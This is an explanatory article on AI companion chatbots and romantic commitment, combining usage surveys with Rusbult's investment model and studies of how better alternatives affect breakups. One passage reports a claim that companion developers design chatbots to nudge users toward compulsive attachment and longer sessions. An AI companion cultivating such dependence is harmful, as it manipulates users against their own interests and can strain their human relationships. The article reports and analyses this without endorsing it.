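# How AI companions could change commitment in human relationships

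## AI companions and their users

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses as a continuing friend or romantic partner. Some companies build chatbots for this purpose, but some users form the same kind of attachment to a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Romantic companions interest researchers who study couples because many of the users already have a human partner. Relationship researchers have long found that people become less committed to a partner when their alternatives look better. Commitment here means the intention to stay, with a long-term outlook and a feeling of attachment to the relationship. A chatbot that answers at any hour and never turns the user down may be a new kind of alternative. Most of the evidence is recent and correlational, so it does not establish whether using a companion lowers commitment or whether less committed people are more likely to use one.

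### How an AI companion works

An AI companion is built on a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next in a passage, and can therefore write plausible replies in a conversation. The companion's persona usually comes from written instructions that the software places before the conversation, giving it a name, a character and a way of talking. On Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, users can choose bots that other people have made (romantic partners, fictional heroes, mentors, therapists) or create their own by specifying a name, a personality and some rules of behavior (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, 2025).

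A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so companion software saves old messages, or a summary of them, and gives the model the relevant parts with each new message. The chatbot can then bring up a user's job interview from last week without a reminder. This continuity matters for attachment. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes companionship as developing through repeated exchanges, which a chatbot with a record of earlier ones can sustain.

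Many companions also have a voice and a face. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), a survey of young American couples, reports that some companions produce pictures or video on request and that many platforms let users call the companion and talk aloud. Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, lets its users design an avatar.

Replika and Character.AI are dedicated companion products, but much romantic use happens elsewhere. Respondents to Willoughby and colleagues' survey used ChatGPT most, ahead of specialty romantic or sexual software, some of it paid. The questionnaire for *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people in relationships with AI companions, lists ChatGPT, Claude and Grok alongside Replika, Character.AI and CHAI, and includes an option for models that people run on their own computers. It also allows for respondents who first used the chatbot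 for help with work or a hobby.

People often start using AI for practical tasks and later come to treat it as a companion. Amelia Tait's *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (2026) describes Vera (a pseudonym), a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who began in 2023 by using AI to count the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025, she and a customized version of Claude had declared their love for each other. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she says. Customizing a chatbot takes little effort. In Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a national survey of people who use chatbots socially or emotionally, 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had assigned it a gender.

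Dedicated companion apps usually offer a free basic service and charge a subscription for extras. Their income depends on people coming back, which gives the companies a reason to keep conversations going. Willoughby and colleagues argue that developers design companions to nudge users toward compulsive attachment and longer sessions, though their survey did not test this. For the makers of general assistants, romance is a side use of a product that earns money in other ways.

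### How common romantic use is

Published estimates of the share of people who use AI companions range from about 2% to more than 20%, mostly because the studies surveyed different groups and asked different questions.

Willoughby and colleagues surveyed 2,431 American adults aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Fifteen percent said they "often" chatted with an AI companion that acts like a committed romantic partner, and another 34% had tried it. *How Gen Z Uses Gen AI* (Lira, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10% of 18- to 28-year-olds in a Gallup survey finished in October 2025 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. In a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, Character.AI users described their relationship with chatbots in their own words, then did so again about a year later. Of the 331 who were still using chatbots at the second survey, 3.3%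 (11 people) described a romantic or intimate partner the first time and 3.6% (12 people) the second.

The gap between 15% and 10% may be smaller than it looks. Gallup's survey included single people, unlike the one by Willoughby and colleagues. Gallup also asked about a one-month period, while Willoughby and colleagues used a four-point scale from "never" to "often" without defining "often". They infer from other surveys that it means at least monthly.

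Sampling is the larger worry. Willoughby and colleagues recruited from commercial online panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, and used quotas to match the national population on sex, region and race, but quotas don't control for other traits. In the final sample, 15% of respondents described themselves as completely or mostly homosexual, far above the share in national surveys of young Americans, and women made up 59% against a target of 52%. Careless answers also distort an estimate most when the behavior is rare. If 3% of a population often uses a romantic companion and one respondent in ten picks at random among four answers, the estimate comes out at about 5%. Willoughby and colleagues used attention checks, flagged likely bots and looked for people who always chose the same end of the scale, but such screening misses some careless respondents. The survey's publishers, the Wheatley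 Institute at Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies, both exist in part to promote marriage, though that is no reason to dismiss the figure.

The 3% figure for Character.AI, by contrast, seems too low for a platform full of romantic characters, but this is because of how the researchers sorted people's answers. In the 2026 study, they had a language model extract descriptions from each answer, grouped similar descriptions by computer, and counted the groups, so the 3% covers only people who called the chatbot a partner. In the 2025 study of 1,131 users of the same platform, they had a model look for romantic words such as "boyfriend" or "lover," and 11.8% of users had used them. They also collected 4,664 chat sessions from 237 volunteers, and 68% of those sessions contained romantic or intimate roleplay. This is the best of the three figures for judging how much romantic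 content users encounter. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that some of this roleplay is closer to writing a story than to keeping up a relationship, so the 3% figure is a better guide to how many users feel a bond with the chatbot.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) surveyed a probability sample of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random (The Next Web, 2026), which avoids the weaknesses of volunteer panels. Four percent of respondents said they ever use chatbots for companionship, and 3% said they use Character.AI. The margin of error for the whole sample was 1.6 points.

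Pew did not ask about romance, but its 4% figure for companionship should be a rough upper limit, since companionship includes friendship. The limit is only rough because someone who flirts with a chatbot for amusement might choose "fun or entertainment" instead. It is also likely to be higher for young adults. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues report that one in five adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support, compared with one in ten of all adults. If companionship follows the same ratio, about 8% of people under 30 use chatbots for company of any kind. Gallup's 10% for romance alone is hard to reconcile with that, and 15% is even harder.

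The full tables from the Elon University survey (Rainie and Husser, 2026) show that 9% of "companion users" had used AI for romantic chat in the past six months. This broad label includes anyone who had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, and it covers 27% of adults who use the internet. This implies that about 2.4% of online adults had used AI for romantic chat. The same calculation for people under 45 gives a little under 4%.

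This survey also used an online panel, so the type of sample cannot explain the whole gap from 15%. The wording probably explains some of it. "Romantic chat" was one box in a list of eleven, and people generally tick fewer boxes in a long list than they would endorse if asked about each item separately. Willoughby and colleagues asked about romantic companions directly. Their consent form had also told people the topic, which may have discouraged those with nothing to report from taking part.

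Some of the most striking figures measure something other than how many people have an AI partner. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, in which roughly a fifth of high school students said that they or someone they knew had had an AI romance. If 2% of students had such a relationship, and each student knew about the love lives of ten others, roughly 20% could truthfully say yes. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 young people around the world found that 33% had an AI companion, according to the news report excerpted in Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), but those companions were not necessarily romantic. Answers about willingness vary even more. The software company Norton reported that 67% of online daters were open to dating a chatbot, while Verasight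 (2026) polled a thousand American adults, not just online daters, and found nearly all of them unlikely to consider AI as a romantic partner.

The most defensible estimate for the United States in 2026 is that a few percent of all adults have recently used AI companions romantically. The rate is higher among people in their twenties, perhaps 4% to 10%. The 15% figure for young people with partners is best read as the top of the range until someone asks the same question of a probability sample.

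### Use by sex and relationship status

Men report more romantic use than women, though the gap is not wide in every survey. Among partnered respondents in Willoughby and colleagues' survey, 17.7% of men and 13.0% of women often chatted with a romantic companion. The gap was widest for sexual use, with 12.3% of men and 5.9% of women often masturbating while talking to one. In the Elon University data, 11% of male companion users and 6% of female ones had used AI for romantic chat. Men were also more likely to be companion users, so this works out to about 3.3% of online men and 1.4% of online women. Pew found no difference between the sexes in using chatbots for companionship, so men's higher use seems limited to romance and sex.

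In Willoughby and colleagues' sample of 18- to 30-year-olds, married respondents reported more AI companion use than dating respondents (17.3% against 13.3%) and more romantic or sexual roleplay (14.5% against 12.2%). Both differences were statistically significant, and they do not fit well with the common picture of the user as a lonely single man. It is unclear why married respondents reported more use. They are probably older than the dating respondents and may differ from them in religion, income or how they answer surveys, and the percentages are not adjusted for these differences.

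The survey also cannot show how partnered people compare with single people, because it left single people out. *Simulated Soulmates*, an Institute for Family Studies article by three of the researchers, suggests that people in relationships may be as likely as lonely single people to use romantic companions, "if not more likely." Its closest comparison is between the researchers' own figure of 15% and Gallup's 10%, which come from different questions and different samples.

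Studies that included both groups give better evidence. On Character.AI in 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that single users were slightly less likely than others to give companionship as their main reason for chatting, and that they used the platform less intensively. A year later, being single predicted neither of these. In the Elon University survey, romantic chat hardly varied with sociability. It was reported by 10% of the least sociable respondents, 7% of the middle group and 9% of the most sociable. These findings show that people with partners or active social lives also use companions, though not that partnered people use them more.

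Vera's husband works a lot, and her friends and family live in another country. Her case resembles the accounts in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, a study based on interviews with 16 young adults and diaries they kept. It concluded that romances with AI form out of unmet needs in relationships. Most interviewees in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) instead started out of curiosity about the technology or after seeing other people's chats on social media, and only one had set out to date an AI. Five had a human partner at the same time. Another ended her relationship with the AI after finding a human partner.

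Users report mixed effects on their relationships. In Willoughby and colleagues' survey, 68% of partnered users said they used companions because they believed it enhanced their real-life relationships, and 54% said companions replaced particular human relationships. At least a fifth must therefore have reported both. When Pew asked chatbot users in general, few of whom use chatbots for companionship, 72% said chatbots neither help nor hurt their relationships with other people, while 13% reported some help and 15% some harm.

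Self-reports collected only once cannot show whether AI companions make people unhappy in their relationships or whether people who are already unhappy are more likely to use them. The investment model, psychologist Caryl Rusbult's theory of why people stay with a partner, gives a reason to expect harm if users come to see the companion as a real alternative to their partner. But a companion might also ease tension in a couple by giving one of them somewhere to vent, or it might have no more effect on the relationship than a video game.

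## How better alternatives weaken commitment

The idea that a better alternative weakens commitment comes from interdependence theory, which the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley developed from the late 1950s onward. Its central concept is dependence, meaning how much a person relies on a relationship for things they want and could not easily get elsewhere. Caryl Rusbult, who studied with Thibaut, extended the theory into the investment model in her 1978 doctoral dissertation.

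### The theory step by step

A relationship brings rewards, such as company, sex and shared jokes, and costs, such as arguments and lost free time. People weigh these by how much each matters to them, and then judge the total against a comparison level, the quality they have come to expect from relationships. That standard depends on their own past and on what they see of other people's relationships. Rusbult (1980), in *Commitment and Satisfaction in Romantic Associations*, defined satisfaction as the difference:

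satisfaction = (rewards − costs) − comparison level

Two people with equally good partners can therefore differ in satisfaction because one of them expects more.

Dependence also varies with the quality of alternatives, meaning how well people think they could meet their needs outside the relationship. *The Investment Model Scale* (Rusbult, Martz and Agnew, 1998) counts friends, family and life on one's own as alternatives, as well as other partners. Dependence is based on the person's own estimate of these alternatives, even if it is wrong.

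Rusbult scored both the current relationship and the best alternative as their value minus the comparison level, which is what a person expects from a relationship. Higher expectations alone therefore make people less satisfied without making it more attractive to leave. Suppose someone's relationship is worth 7 to them, their best alternative is worth 6, and they expect 5. Their satisfaction is 2 and the alternative scores 1, so the relationship leads by 1. If their expectations rise to 8, satisfaction falls to −1 and the alternative falls to −2, so the relationship still leads by 1. If expectations instead stay at 5 and the alternative rises from 6 to 8, the person is as satisfied as before, but the relationship now trails by 1. An AI companion could in principle raise what people expect of a partner or become one of their alternatives.

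*The Investment Model of Commitment Processes* (Rusbult, Agnew and Arriaga, 2011) traces the model to a 1976 drive across the United States, when a friend asked Rusbult why people stick with their partners. Rusbult summarized the existing research, most of which was about what attracts people to each other, and the friend then asked the same question again.

Attraction and satisfaction give a poor answer because many unhappy couples stay together and some fairly happy people leave for someone else. Adding alternatives helps, but it leaves a puzzle. If people simply compared their relationship with the best alternative, one bad month or one charming new colleague would end a great many couples. Rusbult's explanation for why they survive is investment size, which covers everything a person has put into a relationship and would lose by ending it. Some investments go in directly, such as time,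 effort and confidences. Others attach themselves to the relationship over the years, such as a home, children or mutual friends. This gives the full model:

commitment = satisfaction − quality of alternatives + investment size

The equation predicts only the direction of each of the three factors' effects. Researchers estimate from data how much each factor counts.

Rusbult argued that the other three factors influence whether a person stays mostly by changing how committed they are. According to the 2011 chapter, committed people are more likely to hold back from retaliating when a partner is unkind, to give up their own preferences and to forgive a betrayal. They also tend to see tempting alternatives as less attractive, so commitment and alternatives may influence each other.

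The model helps explain why some women return to abusive partners. In 1995, Rusbult and John Martz studied women at a shelter. The women's alternatives and investments were strongly related to whether they stayed committed and went back to their partner, while satisfaction was weakly related or unrelated, depending on how the researchers measured it. In Rusbult's account, a woman may return because of her situation, with nowhere better to go and too much to lose. Before the model, many people took such returns as a sign of something wrong with her personality.

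### The founding tests

Rusbult's 1980 paper began with an experiment on 171 psychology students at the University of North Carolina. Each student read a four-page story and imagined being its main character. In the women's version, Sarah is dating Robert, who has moved away to study. She then meets John, who wants to go out with her. The men read the same story with the sexes reversed.

Rusbult varied three parts of the story. John was either moderately attractive or moderately unattractive in his looks, intelligence, personality and wit. Robert had moved either 60 or 1,000 miles away. Sarah and Robert had been dating for either a month or a year, and in some of the one-year versions, Sarah also worked for Robert's father and would feel she had to quit if she started seeing John.

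The students then rated, on nine-point scales, how likely they were to date John, how attached they felt to the relationship with Robert and how committed they were to it. The combined score could range from 3 to 27. Averaged across the other conditions, it was 18.7 when John was unappealing and 16.5 when he was appealing. It rose from 16.6 with the smallest investment to 18.6 with the largest. A more attractive rival therefore lowered commitment about as much as a year together and a job at stake raised it. Robert's distance changed the score by less than one point, which was not statistically significant.

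John's appeal had no significant effect on how satisfied the students were with Robert. This result separates the investment model from a theory based on happiness alone, since a better alternative reduced commitment without making the relationship less pleasant. Because Rusbult controlled which students read which story, John's appeal must have caused the difference in commitment. But the students were only imagining a relationship. One of the three commitment questions, about dating John, also nearly measures his appeal directly, although Rusbult found that answers to all three changed in a similar way.

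In the second part of the paper, she surveyed 111 students about a real relationship, past or present. Satisfaction alone accounted for 42% of the variation in their commitment. Adding alternatives and investments raised that to 61%.

Neither test followed couples over time, so Rusbult ran a third, described in *A Longitudinal Test of the Investment Model* (1983). She recruited 34 students at Franklin and Marshall College, one from each couple, who had been dating their partners for about four weeks on average. Every 17 days for seven months, up to 12 times, they rated their relationship on each part of the model. Rusbult then calculated a trend for each person and averaged the trends separately for those who stayed, those who ended the relationship and those whose partner ended it. A positive trend means that the rating rose over the study.

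| Average trend | Stayed (24 people) | Partner left them (4) | Left their partner (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | +0.42 | +0.35 | −0.07 |
| Quality of alternatives | −0.41 | −0.15 | +0.46 |
| Investment size | +0.54 | +0.60 | −0.20 |
| Commitment | +0.51 | +0.25 | −0.34 |

People who left their relationships saw their alternatives improve while they withdrew what they had invested. People whose partners left them enjoyed the relationship a little less than those who stayed together, and their reported costs rose faster, but their alternatives kept getting worse and they invested as heavily as anyone. Rusbult called this second pattern entrapment. The two groups differed more in their alternatives and investments than in their satisfaction.

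These comparisons are based on nine people, and those who left their partners came from different couples than those whose partners left them. The trends cover the same months, so they do not show whether alternatives improved before or after commitment fell.

The 1998 paper repeated the comparison with ratings collected in advance. Rusbult and colleagues asked students about their relationships and reached 137 of them by telephone two to five months later, when 36 of the relationships had ended. The 30 people who had ended the relationship themselves or by mutual agreement had averaged 4.36 for commitment on a scale from 0 to 8, compared with 6.79 for people still with their partners. The six people whose partners had left them had averaged 6.97, and had rated their alternatives lower than either of the other groups did. This group is again very small, but the pattern matches the one from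 1983.

This follow-up also tested whether satisfaction, alternatives and investments affect breakups through commitment. Commitment alone explained 23% of the variation in who broke up. The other three factors together explained 21%, and all four explained 27%, which was not a significant improvement. Commitment also predicted breakups better than the Dyadic Adjustment Scale, a standard questionnaire on how well a couple gets along. If the model is right, an AI companion that threatens a relationship should lower the user's commitment before it leads to a breakup, and researchers can look for that drop without waiting for couples to separate.

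### How much alternatives matter

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give better estimates than any single sample of students. *Commitment and its theorized determinants* (Le and Agnew, 2003) combined 52 studies with 11,582 participants. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. According to the 2011 chapter, the average correlation with commitment was 0.68 for satisfaction, −0.48 for quality of alternatives and 0.46 for investment size. Together the three factors explained 61% of the variation in commitment, the same share as in Rusbult's first survey. The results hardly varied with ethnicity or the length of the relationship.

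*Commitment in relationships* (Tran, Judge and Kashima, 2019) updated the analysis with a larger collection of 202 samples and 50,427 people. Commitment had a correlation of 0.65 with satisfaction, 0.53 with investments and −0.43 with alternatives. The link with alternatives was the weakest of the three, but still substantial.

Commitment also predicts whether people later stay. In 12 of the studies that Le and Agnew pooled, the correlation between the two was 0.47. These figures include some commitments outside romance, such as to a job. A later meta-analysis, which the 2011 chapter also reports, looked only at unmarried couples. Across 137 studies of nearly 38,000 people, those whose relationships ended had been about 0.83 standard deviations less committed than those whose relationships lasted. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.

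The raw correlation between alternatives and commitment overstates the separate effect of alternatives, because people who rate their alternatives highly also tend to be less satisfied and less invested. Regression weights correct for this overlap. Each is the change in commitment, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation increase in one factor while the other two stay the same. Rusbult and colleagues list Le and Agnew's average weights as 0.510 for satisfaction, −0.217 for alternatives and 0.240 for investments.

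Suppose a person of average commitment finds that their alternatives have improved by half a standard deviation. Their predicted change in commitment is 0.5 × −0.217, or about −0.11 standard deviations. If commitment scores follow a bell curve, that moves them from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. A fall in satisfaction of 0.11 ÷ 0.510, or about 0.21 standard deviations, would have the same predicted effect. An improvement in alternatives is therefore predicted to lower commitment about two-fifths as much as an equal fall in satisfaction.

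The effect on breakups is smaller still. About 26% of the relationships in the 1998 follow-up ended within a few months. Multiplying the lost commitment by the 0.47 correlation between commitment and staying together raises that figure by about two percentage points, to roughly 28%. An increase of that size would be hard to detect in a study of a few hundred couples, but across millions of people it would mean many more separations.

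Other published weights give a larger effect. The weight for alternatives ranged from −0.29 to −0.32 in the 1998 paper's student samples, which would make the loss of commitment about 0.15 standard deviations. If the better alternative also made the person less satisfied with their partner and less inclined to invest, the raw correlation of −0.48 would be the better guide, and the loss would be about 0.24 standard deviations. This could happen through contrast effects, in which a partner looks worse beside something more attractive.

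However, the way researchers measure these factors probably inflates all of these numbers. In Rusbult's 1983 study, one of the two questions about alternatives asked how they compared with the current relationship. Someone who had grown unhappy with their partner would give a higher answer even if their options had not changed. The 1998 commitment scale includes an item on the likelihood of dating someone else within the next year, which overlaps with how appealing other people seem. Two scales that partly measure the same thing will correlate because of that overlap alone.

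### Do better alternatives cause people to leave?

The weights in the worked example come from comparing different people at one time. They predict how one person's commitment will change only if better alternatives lower commitment, but low commitment could also make alternatives seem better. For example, a person who has already decided to leave may start to notice how pleasant other people are. Rusbult saw a hint of this in 1983, when participants' alternatives got worse as their relationships went on, which her model gave no reason to expect. She suggested that other people might stop approaching someone they know to be taken, or that attached people might come to see others as less attractive. If the second explanation is right, alternatives are partly a result of commitment.

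Experiments avoid this problem, but researchers cannot ethically give one partner in a real couple a better option. Besides the story about Sarah and John, the 2011 chapter describes two experiments that varied satisfaction, alternatives and investments all at once. The results matched the model's predictions, but the experiments looked at commitment to the American "war on terror" rather than to a partner.

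Demographers and economists have also looked at whether divorce is more common where potential partners are plentiful. A couple's feelings do not change how many single people live nearby, so if divorce is more common in those places, the alternatives are probably contributing to it.

South and Lloyd (1995), in *Spousal Alternatives and Marital Dissolution*, combined a national survey of young people in the United States with 1980 census data on their local areas. Among non-Hispanic whites, marriages were most likely to break up where potential spouses were abundant. They concluded that many people remain open to other relationships while married.

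*Changing partners* (2001) found that couples were more likely to divorce when the wife worked in an occupation with many men and few women, but the sex ratio of the husband's occupation made no difference. The effects of the wife's occupation and of the local supply of potential partners were just as strong in couples with few other risk factors for divorce as in couples with many. This suggests that alternatives don't only threaten marriages that are already in trouble.

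*Higher divorce risk when mates are plentiful?* (Uggla and Andersson, 2018) reports a similar pattern in Danish register data on people who married between 1981 and 2002. The larger the share of the opposite sex in a person's occupational sector, the higher their risk of divorce. The study adjusted for age at marriage, length of marriage, education and number of children. Unlike in the American study, the link held for both sexes and was somewhat stronger for men.

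Selection could explain part of these results. People choose their occupations, and someone who enjoys the company of the opposite sex might both pick a mixed workplace and divorce more readily. Couples have less control over who lives around them, but places with many single people differ in many other ways. South and Lloyd, for example, also found more breakups where people moved house often.

Evidence from China is less open to this objection, because the supply of partners changed there for reasons that had little to do with anyone's marriage. From the late 1970s, the one-child policy led many parents who wanted a son to abort female fetuses, and by 2000 about 122 boys were born for every 100 girls in rural areas. Enforcement varied by place and year, so some women had many more potential husbands than others. *Gender Imbalance, Marriage Stability, and Divorce Rate* (Chai, Sun and Zhang,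 2024) compared women by birth year and prefecture, an administrative area smaller than a province, and adjusted for lasting differences between prefectures and between birth years.

Chai and colleagues found that women were more likely to divorce where there were more men per woman. Yet by most measures these women had better marriages. Their husbands had more education and higher incomes, their homes were larger, and the women reported less depression. If satisfaction alone determined divorce, they should have divorced less. Chai and colleagues argue that these women divorced more because they had better options outside the marriage. As evidence, they show that where men were plentiful, divorced and widowed women were more likely to remarry, and those who did tended to find better-off husbands. The effect on divorce was also stronger where incomes were more unequal, which the researchers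 attribute to the larger number of wealthy men a married woman might meet.

This is the closest real-life parallel to Rusbult's story experiment, because a better alternative raised the risk of a breakup while the relationship itself stayed good or improved. But husbands in these areas also spent more time caring for their families and had worse mental health, and that strain may have caused some of the extra divorces. The study also measured divorce, not commitment, so it could not test whether commitment fell first.

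Studies of other sex-ratio imbalances give mixed results. Chai and colleagues cite research showing that a shortage of men after the First World War reduced divorce in France, while shortages after the Second World War raised it in Russia and Japan. These cases are hard to interpret because war also damages mental health and changes who works. *Patterns of Family Formation in Response to Sex Ratio Variation* (Schacht and Kramer, 2016) found that American men were more likely to marry, live in a family and be sexually committed to a single partner where women were scarce.

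The investment model is consistent with these mixed results. When women are scarce, they have more alternatives and men have fewer, so wives should become less committed and husbands more so. The effect on the couple depends on which change is larger, and Chai and colleagues' economic model can produce either result. A new alternative open to both partners would not have these offsetting effects. If AI companions work as alternatives at all, the sex-ratio studies may therefore understate their effect on couples.

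### Present happiness and expected happiness

In the investment model, commitment depends partly on how satisfied people are now. *Expectations for future relationship satisfaction* (2017) argues that it depends more on how satisfied they expect to be, because deciding whether to end a relationship also requires a view of how it is likely to go. New parents may be exhausted and irritable with each other but have no thought of separating, because they expect life to get easier. Someone who is happy today may begin to withdraw on learning that their partner never wants children.

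Other research supports a forward-looking version of the model. Wind Goodfriend and Christopher Agnew argued in 2008 that people lose their plans in a breakup, as well as what they have already invested. They found that future plans strongly predicted commitment even after accounting for past investments. This would explain why couples can be very committed after only a few months together.

Agnew and Paul Etcheverry found that commitment also depends on whether the people who matter to someone approve of the relationship. Agnew and others later combined these findings in a revised model, which explained more than three-quarters of the variation in commitment, compared with 61% for the original. The revised model merges satisfaction and alternatives into a single factor, which is how a relationship's outcomes compare with the person's standards.

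If expectations matter this much, the worked example needs a qualification. The weight of 0.510 for satisfaction comes from questions about the present, but it probably partly reflects expectations, since people who are happy now usually expect to stay happy. A fall in satisfaction of 0.21 standard deviations would then reduce commitment by less than the calculation implies if the person thought it would pass, and by more if they thought it was permanent. Expectations also matter for alternatives, since a person who sees little in today's chatbots might still regard them as a growing option if they expect next year's to be much better.

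## When an AI companion counts as an alternative to a partner

Rusbult and colleagues counted friends, family and being on one's own among the alternatives to a partner. The 2011 chapter lists companionship, security, intimacy, sexuality and belonging among people's most important needs. A chatbot that meets one or two of these needs could count as an alternative, just as a close friend does.

An AI companion could therefore weaken a relationship without replacing the partner. Suppose a woman relies on her husband for conversation, sex, help with the children and half the rent. If she begins talking through her day with a chatbot instead, she still needs him for everything else but depends on him a little less. Other things being equal, the model predicts that her commitment will fall slightly, even if she doesn't see the chatbot as a rival. How far it falls depends on which needs a companion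 can meet and how well.

### What a companion can and cannot supply

AI is probably best at meeting the need to be heard. A chatbot answers at any hour, and people often perceive its replies as highly empathic. Desmond Ong and his colleagues call this the "AI advantage," according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports that feeling understood and validated by a chatbot tends to make people feel close to it.

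*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) compared how close people feel to an AI with how close they feel to another person. In the study, 492 students in Germany spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers with a stranger of their own gender, using questions that psychologists designed to make strangers feel close quickly. Some answered small-talk questions, and others answered personal ones, such as what their most treasured memory was. The stranger's answers came either from real students or from students invented by PaLM 2, a Google language model. The researchers had collected all of these answers in advance, so none of them responded to what the participant wrote.

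In the first study, everyone believed they were talking to a person. After personal questions, students who received the AI's answers felt closer to their partner than those who received a real student's (4.48 against 3.85, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation). After small talk, there was no significant difference. The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and students felt closer to partners who disclosed more. Real people have reasons to hold back from strangers that don't apply to a fictional character.

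In the second study, the researchers used the personal questions again but told some students that their partner was an AI. The table shows how much closeness rose during the conversation.

| Who wrote the answers | Students believed it was a person | Students believed it was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI | +1.33 | +1.02 |
| Person | +1.07 | +1.03 |

Students who believed they were talking to an AI felt less close to it and wrote shorter replies. Because the same answers appeared under both labels, the belief must have caused the difference. It removed the AI's lead over a human stranger and left the two about level. People who use AI companions know they are talking to an AI, so the right-hand column is closer to their situation, although they have chosen to use one and may mind talking to an AI less than the average student does.

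The experiment provides only limited evidence about couples. It measured friendly closeness after one short conversation, and the AI's answers came from a model far behind today's. It also compared the AI with strangers, whereas a user with a partner compares it with someone who knows them well but may be tired or irritable.

Companionship is harder to test because it builds up over months. For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues asked 101 Replika users to rate several of their relationships. The users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, were more satisfied with it and more confident that they could count on it when things went wrong. They rated only a close family member higher. But the relationships they rated did not include a romantic partner, and the users came from Reddit forums about the app. They also felt about as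 close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so many may have had few close friendships to compare with Replika.

A companion may also relieve loneliness better in the moment than over time. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, the marketing scholar Erik Hermann writes that De Freitas's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* provided the first rigorous evidence that companions can relieve loneliness momentarily, about as well as talking to a person does. In the newsletter BrainPost, Lila Metko summarizes a more recent study in which AI made people feel better immediately, but human relationships did more to reduce loneliness in the long run.

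Chatbots can supply some of what people want from sex. New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams* describes a woman who turns to her Replika for the sex she can't have with her husband, who is dying of multiple sclerosis. But a chatbot cannot touch anyone, and many users miss physical contact. In a University of Michigan survey, 27 of 50 people in relationships with chatbots were interested in making the relationship physical, for example by giving the chatbot a robot body.

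AI companions are weaker at providing security. A chatbot is patient and predictable, which helps people feel safe confiding in it, but it can't pay half the rent or look after someone with the flu. Its patience also depends on a company that can suddenly change the product.

A shared life is even harder to imitate. Participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* told their companions when they were leaving for school and described bedtime conversations as a ritual, and many imagined a future together. Some Replika users have AI sons and daughters, including a woman in the New York Magazine article who has two AI children and cannot have children herself. These routines may be comforting, but they don't require users to compromise over where to live or get up for a crying baby. Smith, Bradbury and Karney argue in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (2025) that because chatbots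 make only superficial requests, users miss the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for them.

Young people seem to distinguish between an AI companion and a potential partner. In *Character style and relational judgments in human–AI romance* (Niu, She and colleagues, 2026), 134 people, whose average age was 20, watched half-minute videos of AI-generated characters and a real student of the opposite sex. They trusted the real person more than any of the AI characters. They also rated the real person higher on commitment, which included willingness to marry, than two of the three types of character. The difference from the third type, anime, was not significant. Intimacy and passion depended more on the match between viewer and character. Women reported more intimacy toward the anime man, and men reported more passion toward the most lifelike woman. These are first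 impressions of characters that could not reply, so they show what people expect of an AI partner before they have had one.

### Satisfaction with AI and human relationships

In a Michigan survey, *The Imitation of Intimacy*, Masterson, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared whole relationships. They recruited 50 people in a relationship with a chatbot, 50 with a long-distance partner and 50 with a partner nearby. The long-distance group helped separate the effect of having a human partner from the effect of having that partner nearby. All 150 answered the same questions about intimacy, loneliness and satisfaction.

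The chatbot group reported less intimacy, averaging 5.70 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.16 for long-distance couples and 6.18 for couples who lived near each other. Masterson and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction and concluded that digital bonds can be as satisfying as human ones.

That conclusion goes further than the analysis supports. The comparison of satisfaction adjusted for intimacy, so it shows only that people who felt equally intimate with their partner or chatbot were about equally satisfied. But the chatbot group felt less intimate, and intimacy strongly predicted satisfaction. If intimacy were the only difference between the groups, chatbot users would be about 0.3 standard deviations less satisfied. A survey with 50 people per group could easily miss such a modest gap.

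Masterson and colleagues also dropped a question about love from the satisfaction scale because it did not fit statistically with the others. AI and human partners might be expected to differ most on that question. The survey probably also makes chatbots look better because people who get bored with one can stop using it and would never have qualified for the survey, while people often stay in disappointing human relationships. Still, an alternative can matter without being as good as a partner, and an average score of 5.70 out of 7 is high enough for a chatbot to count as an alternative for these users.

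### A certain option that does not require leaving

Someone who leaves a partner in the hope of finding a better one has to search, risk rejection and accept that the new person will have faults. An AI companion is available immediately, almost never turns the user down and can be shaped to the user's taste. A 45-year-old woman said it took her six weeks to get her Replika to treat her the way she likes, according to The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies*. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, users said they stayed because the companion required little effort and spared them the guilt of burdening other people.

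A small example shows why certainty matters. Suppose a man rates his marriage at 6 out of 10 and single life at 3. He thinks that if he left, he would have a 30% chance of finding a partner worth 9, and that dating would cost him 1 point in effort and rejection. Leaving is then worth:

0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 3 − 1 = 3.8

Now suppose that single life with an AI companion would be worth 5. The companion is much less appealing than the partner he might find, but he can be nearly sure of getting it, so it beats the gamble of looking for someone new. His best alternative has improved from 3.8 to about 5, so his marriage is better by only about 1 point, down from 2.2. He may still be happy to stay, but a bad year could now be enough to make him leave.

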